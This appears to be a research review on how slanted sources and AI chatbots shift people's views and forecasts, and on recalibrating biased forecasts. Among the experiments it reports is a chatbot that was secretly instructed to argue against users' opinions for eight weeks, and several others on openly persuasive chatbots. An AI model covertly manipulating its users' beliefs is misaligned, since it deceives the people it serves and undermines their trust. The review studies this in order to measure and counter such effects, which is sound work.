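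In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) showed 483 participants ten search results on a topic such as whether obesity is a disease, along with a short AI overview, and also played them an AI-generated podcast. Each page had five results on each side, and the researchers slanted the page by changing their order. They slanted the podcasts by telling the model which sources to focus on. Attitudes changed more when people heard the podcast first, and more on moderately controversial topics than on highly controversial ones. Since every version of a page had the same articles, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a search finds only one side.

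### Slant in everyday use

These experiments ensured that people saw the slanted material. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot and let them choose their own topics. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

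Retrieved news could have a larger effect because it reaches people when they ask about the subject. Someone who asks whether the town will fall gets the slant in the answer. That makes a smaller test in the same study more relevant. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favorable or a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues did not test slanted sources, but they say these could have larger effects than their hidden instructions did.

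### Whether warnings help

In three papers, researchers randomized what people learned before they talked with a persuasive chatbot: *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026).

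| Experiment | Participants | What people learned | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 Americans | AI can have instructions to persuade and may select information | −48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 UK adults | The chatbot is an AI | No detectable change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Same experiment | The chatbot's aim and its instructions | About −50% |
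| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans | ChatGPT is biased against their party | −28% |

The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI probably failed because people already knew it was one. At least 98% of every group said so afterward. Warnings about persuasion worked better, which seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing bias didn't help. But they asked about bias after the conversation and had few participants, so the randomized warnings are stronger evidence.

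A warning can also make people reject good information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the consensus among economists and against a misconception the person held. Without a warning, 34% of people fully gave up the misconception, compared with 22% of those who received the strongest warning. Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models.

These results may not apply to slanted retrieval. The chatbots had instructions to persuade, and a company could disclose those instructions. When the slant comes from the articles a search finds, there may be no such instructions. The warning that Orchinik and Rand used would still be accurate, because it also told people that an answer may emphasize one side.

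### Errors that a whole crowd shares

Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and four people working independently forecast 30%, 36%, 44% and 50%. Their errors cancel, and the average is 40%. If all four then use an assistant that raises their forecasts by 8 points, the average is 48%. Adding more people who use the same assistant won't lower that average back to 40%.

If each person's error consists of a shared tilt b and an independent part with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is

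b² + σ²/n.

The table compares people working alone with people whose assistant makes them more consistent but gives them all the same tilt.

| | Independent error (σ) | Shared tilt (b) | Squared error, one person | Squared error, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 points | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| With the assistant | 6 points | 5 points | 61 | 25.4 |

Each person's forecast improves, but the crowd's combined forecast gets much worse. An organization that tests the assistant on one employee at a time would see only the improvement.

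The forecasting experiment provides weak evidence of this. Without the Bitcoin question, the flawed assistant reduced the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47, but the error based on each group's median rose from 0.15 to 0.28. With all six questions, the median-based error fell, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about crowds. It is also unclear from their description whether they scored the median forecast or took the median of people's errors. If they took the median of errors, the median-based figures describe a typical user rather than a crowd.

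Using several models may not restore independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without retrieval. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated sources, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, close to Spiro's figure of 1.3. Some of this correlation doesn't come from bias, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. All three models' forecasts were also too high on average, by 7 to 14 points, which is clearer evidence of a shared tilt.

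Newer models also make similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that the best combinations used accurate models whose errors differed, and that Grok 4 was especially useful for this reason. Combining different models would help less if they all read the same slanted coverage.

Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the crowd's forecasts did not move detectably toward the models' forecasts once Spiro accounted for movement toward the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimated one. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, who may rely less on a chatbot than most people do.

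### From slanted news to a person's forecast

None of these studies varies only the slant of the retrieved news and measures the effect on people's forecasts. He et al. varied the sources together with the model's political outlook, and measured trust in headlines. Schoenegger et al. measured forecasts, but their assistants retrieved nothing.

A study that did both would need open questions that will resolve within weeks. For each question, the researchers would save sets of true articles, matched for length, date and quality, that favor "yes", favor "no" or balance the two. The model and its instructions would stay the same. Participants would make a forecast, consult the assistant and forecast again, while another group worked without an assistant.

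The researchers would also have to record the assistant's own forecast and check which facts from the articles appeared in its answer, because summaries can tone down their sources. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, 56% of articles that expressed anger received a neutral summary. If the "yes" articles raised the assistant's forecast by 4 points and people's forecasts by 2, half of the assistant's shift would have passed to its users. If changes in people's forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would need about 880 independent forecasts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups.

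Measuring shared errors would require many people to answer each question. In one group, everyone's assistant would read articles with the same slant. In a second group, half the participants would have an assistant that had read articles slanted toward "yes", and the other half would have one that had read articles slanted toward "no". If slant makes people's errors alike, averaging their answers should remove much more of the error in the second group than in the first.

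## Correcting forecasts with questions that have resolved

Averaging forecasts can't remove a bias that they all share. Once some questions have resolved, though, an analyst can estimate the bias by comparing forecasts with outcomes, then adjust later forecasts. This method, called recalibration, is easy to apply because it needs only the old probabilities and outcomes. It works best on errors that are similar across questions, such as hedging or a small model's tendency toward "yes". Errors from slanted news are harder to correct because they vary with the topic and the sources.

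### Shifting and stretching probabilities

The usual method, Platt scaling, converts each forecast p to log-odds, logit(p), and fits a straight line:

logit(p′) = a + b logit(p).

The analyst chooses the a and b that make the corrected forecasts, p′, best fit the known outcomes. The intercept, a, moves every forecast toward "yes" or "no". The slope, b, moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and toward 50% if it is below 1. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) applies the same formula to market prices, interpreting a as directional bias and b as a sign of whether prices are too cautious or too extreme.

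Suppose events forecast at 50% happened 40% of the time, and events forecast at 10% happened 5% of the time. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so a is logit(0.40), or −0.405. For the second group, −2.944 = −0.405 + b × (−2.197), so b is 1.16. With these values, a new forecast of 80% becomes 77%.

If all the resolved questions have similar forecasts, the analyst can't estimate a and b separately. Suppose a model gives every town an 8.5% chance of falling and 5% of them fall. The first two corrections in the table both fix that error, but they give very different results for other forecasts.

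| Original forecast | a = −0.57, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1.24 | a = 0, b = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 8.5% | 5% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 74% | 81% |

The first correction treats the error as a bias toward "yes", and the second treats it as hedging. Only questions with higher forecasts would show which correction is right.

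Platt scaling also corrects equal forecasts by the same amount. If slanted articles inflated one town's forecast to 8.5% and another town's forecast of 8.5% is accurate, it lowers both to 5%.

### What each part of the AIA Forecaster contributes

Alur and colleagues used the correction in the table's last column. They took its slope, √3 (about 1.73), from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it, to avoid tuning the system to its own test questions. They also used 498 ForecastBench questions to measure what the other parts of the AIA Forecaster contribute.

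| Part of the system | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the agents | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor instead of a simple average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Statistical correction of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search made the largest difference. Its effect was even larger in a live test on 64 markets that soon closed, where the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search was worse than the system would have got by always answering 50%. Results also depended on the choice of search service and on whether the system could ask follow-up questions. With the weaker service and a fixed list of queries, search improved the score only to 0.1217.

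The supervisor's contribution is less certain. It replaces the average only when it has high confidence in its own revision. A supervisor that reread the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, and Alur and colleagues found that such models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor appears to improve the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125, but those figures come from separate comparisons, whose scores for a single forecast differ by 0.0017, more than the apparent gain. The complete system scored 0.1076, the same as the corrected average, so the supervisor may add little once the correction is in place.

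The system scored slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110 before the correction and slightly better after it, though the difference after correction was not statistically significant. When Alur and colleagues fitted the slope on a different set of questions, the system scored 0.1104, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

None of these tests measured slant, and a correction with a = 0 can't remove a tilt toward one side. Near 50%, it makes the tilt larger. If slanted articles raise a forecast from 50% to 53.5%, the correction changes those forecasts to 50% and 56%, so pass-through grows from 3.5 points to 6. Pass-through shrinks for low forecasts, where 5% and 8.5% become 0.6% and 1.6%. But if the town's true chance is 5%, both corrected forecasts are too low.

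A fixed slope can also become outdated as models improve. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same √3 correction worsened a newer ensemble's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and made its forecasts for an event and for its opposite less consistent. Fitting the correction to the model is safer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that fitted Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 and cut its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. The gain depends on how badly calibrated the model was. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that recalibration on scientific hypotheses lowered Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models that had not been trained on the task, but by at most 0.007 for three that had.

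### Tilts that cancel in the average

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to each of 200 events, 100 of them captures of towns and 100 diplomatic agreements. If 17 of the captures and 23 of the agreements happen, the forecasts are 3 points too high for captures and 3 points too low for agreements. But 40 of the 200 events happen, exactly 20%, so directional bias is zero, the calibration curve looks perfect, and Platt scaling leaves every forecast unchanged.

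Le found that calibration varied by subject in the prices of political contracts on Kalshi one to three hours before they closed. The overall slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and those on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, though from few trades. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration errors in language models that also vary across subjects and types of question.

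The stricter standard is multicalibration, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines as calibration within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For slant, the list should include direction as well as topic. If half the questions ask whether a town will fall and half ask whether it will hold, a tilt toward the attacker raises the first half and lowers the second, and the intercept misses it. An analyst could add a term:

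logit(p′) = a + b logit(p) + c d,

where d is +1 if "yes" favors the attacker and −1 if it favors the defenders. Now a corrects a drift toward "yes" and c corrects a slant toward one side. Multiplying d by the share of retrieved articles from outlets friendly to the attacker would let the correction grow with the slant of the sources.

Each extra term or group in a correction leaves less data per estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups its results on prediction-market questions by subject, with 83 questions on sports but only 6 on world affairs and 4 on economics. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) handles small groups by giving each source of questions its own intercept and adding a penalty that pulls the intercepts toward a shared value. Murphy's model was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident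 on economic statistics, but the correction produced no statistically clear gain overall. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applies the overall correction to any group with no resolved questions, and corrects nothing until at least 150 questions have resolved.

### How many resolved questions a correction needs

For a tilt t and a base rate p, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt at the usual 5% significance level is about

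n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / t².

Detecting a tilt of 3.5 points at a base rate of 5% takes 7.84 × 0.0475 / 0.001225, or about 300 questions. A forecaster who gives each of 300 towns an 8.5% chance of capture expects about 26 captures, while about 15 should happen. With 65 towns, the chance of detecting the same tilt is at best about one in four.

The number of questions needed depends on several assumptions. The formula uses the spread of outcomes at the true rate of 5%. A test that instead uses the spread implied by the 8.5% forecasts needs about 435 questions. Forecasts that separate likely captures from unlikely ones need fewer. In the Ukraine data of Khandoga and colleagues, the gap between price and outcome had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 22 for a constant forecast. This smaller spread would reduce the requirement to about 93 questions. Smaller tilts, and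 questions with base rates closer to 50%, require many more. Detecting a 1-point tilt at a 5% base rate takes about 3,700 questions, and detecting the two 3-point tilts in the example above would take about 1,400 per topic.

An analyst who wants separate corrections for five topics, two directions and three mixes of sources has 30 groups, and at 300 resolved questions per group needs 9,000. ForecastBench publishes 250 market questions every two weeks. Murphy found that about 100 from each of two rounds in fall 2025 had resolved by the following April. At that rate, collecting 9,000 resolved questions would take about three and a half years, even if they fell evenly into the groups. Fitting one term for direction and one for sources needs far less data, but it assumes that each has the same effect on every topic.

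Questions about the same war are not independent, so the formula for correlated sources applies to them too. Suppose an analyst has one question about each of 300 towns, in 30 groups of ten, and the towns in each group lie on the same stretch of front. If errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 questions provide only as much information as 107 independent ones, and the analyst would need about 840 towns to match 300 independent questions.

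Repeated forecasts on one question add even less, because they share an outcome. Khandoga and colleagues had 382 forecast dates for 65 territorial markets, or about six per market. If errors within a market had a correlation of 0.9, those dates would provide about as much information as 71 independent questions. Khandoga and colleagues report much lower correlations for the models, from 0.008 to 0.141, but they presumably measured the models' errors against later prices, which differ from date to date. In Le's trading data, allowing for correlation between trades on the same event made the standard errors roughly 50 times larger, equivalent to dividing the number of trades by about 2,500.

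Repeated forecasts of the same question can also make a correction look better than it is. Murphy tested each forecast with a correction fitted to all the others, possibly including forecasts of the same question at other dates, and warns that the results may be optimistic. An analyst should keep all forecasts of a question together and test the correction only on later questions. The old forecasts must also be free of leakage.

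### Market prices as a reference

Market prices give an analyst much more data than outcomes do, because every open question has a price. In their live test, Alur and colleagues could score forecasts on 64 markets against outcomes but could compare 1,750 forecasts on open markets with prices.

But recalibrating to prices copies the market's errors, such as Polymarket's 3.5-point overestimate of Russian captures. Le found that political prices on Kalshi are too close to 50%. By Le's slope alone, a 70-cent contract a week before it closes implies a probability of about 83%, and an 8-cent contract about 1%. The error also differs by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports.

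An analyst could first recalibrate the prices using the many contracts that have already resolved. Le had 210,608 such contracts from Kalshi alone. Recalibration would reduce errors common to political markets, but correcting a tilt specific to the war in Ukraine would still require resolved questions about the war. Prices also can't reveal a slant that traders have absorbed from the same articles as the model.

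It is sometimes better to use a market price as part of the forecast. On 1,610 harder questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), while a mix of about one-third forecaster and two-thirds market scored 0.106. The mix should reduce slant that comes only from the model's articles, though Alur and colleagues did not test this.

### Scoring outlets by what happens

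A forecasting system could keep a record of how each outlet's articles affect its forecasts, instead of correcting the final probability. Khandoga and colleagues made a first attempt by comparing the sources that models cited, but their comparison can't separate an outlet's effect from the difficulty of the questions on which models cite it.

Random removal would solve that problem. For each question, the system would make one forecast with an outlet's articles and one without them. The outlet's score would be the average of

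(p_without − o)² − (p_with − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive score means the articles improved the forecasts.

The obstacle is again the number of resolved questions needed. Suppose an outlet raises forecasts from a correct 5% to 8.5%. Comparing the two forecasts reveals the 3.5-point shift immediately, without any outcomes. Showing that the shift worsens the Brier score takes about 1,200 independent resolved questions, four times as many as detecting the tilt from outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues' Ukraine archive had 2,217 web domains and an average of about seven articles from each, so most outlets would never have enough data for a reliable score of their own. Grouping outlets by owner, country or the agency they copy from would help if the outlets in a group share a slant.

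These scores also depend on the forecaster. Lu and Zhang's invented articles arguing for "no" improved the forecasts of a model that leaned heavily toward "yes", and an outlet slanted toward "no" could earn a good score the same way. If the model no longer leaned toward "yes", the same outlet would make its forecasts worse. It would be better to record the direction of each outlet's errors too.

### Training models on outcomes

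Developers can also train the model itself on resolved questions. The model makes several forecasts on a question, receives a higher reward for those closer to the outcome, and becomes more likely to produce forecasts like them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that rewarding only right or wrong answers can worsen calibration even as accuracy rises, because a confident mistake receives the same reward as a cautious one. A reward based on the Brier score is highest on average when the model reports the true probability given what it has read.

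*AlphaBet* applied this to an agent that does its own searching. Its developers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates each, for a total of 3,965 event-date combinations. The events happened after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. On 230 later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This score adds up the errors over all the possible answers to a question, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771.

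To find the source of the gain, the developers took the articles each version had found and gave them to several models that could not search. Articles chosen by the trained agent improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions read the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. It also led by 0.035 when neither saw any articles, so more than half of the 0.06 advantage may have come from general habits, such as making less extreme guesses, rather than from reading the news better.

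*Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports large improvements in calibration and accuracy from training on real events. In *Automated Oracle*, the blogger accelxr reports that calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on synthetic questions and by about half on Metaculus questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents for eight days on live questions as they resolved, and the agents' forecasts improved on a separate set of 500 questions.

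*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training can also push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and accelxr describes an experiment in which 39% of forecasts ended up at those extremes. The developers of *AlphaBet* traced part of this problem to a common step that rescales rewards within each batch of attempts. Removing it improved the probabilities without significantly changing how often the model's first choice was right. Events that are correctly given a 70% chance still fail to happen three times in ten, and Xu and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened.

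A model trained this way could in principle learn that a capture follows one outlet's reports of an advance less often than another's. None of these experiments tested whether models do. The incentive to learn this is also weak, because a 3.5-point tilt worsens the Brier score by only about 0.0012, and training will mostly reward correcting larger errors.

### Questions without outcomes, and slant that changes

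Some questions resolve too late to help, such as those in ForecastBench with deadlines as late as 2050. A correction learned from short-term questions about towns may not suit a forecast about the next decade. Other questions never resolve, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. A summary of a disputed policy has no outcome either, so an analyst can't recalibrate it and has to rely on stance quotas or on counting which side's facts the summary keeps.

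The slant may also change before the analyst has measured it. The Ukraine dataset contained 65 territorial markets from about one year. At that pace, collecting 300 markets would take more than four and a half years. The outlets, the search system, the model and the war would all change in that time.

A correction can do harm after the sources change. Suppose the relief agency learned a correction of a = −0.57 when its articles favored the attacker, and has since switched to a balanced set of sources. Its model now correctly gives a town a 10% chance of falling, but the correction lowers that to 5.9%. The agency moves its stock only when the chance is above 7%, so it leaves the stock in place. Its expected loss is 10 units, while moving the stock would have cost 7.
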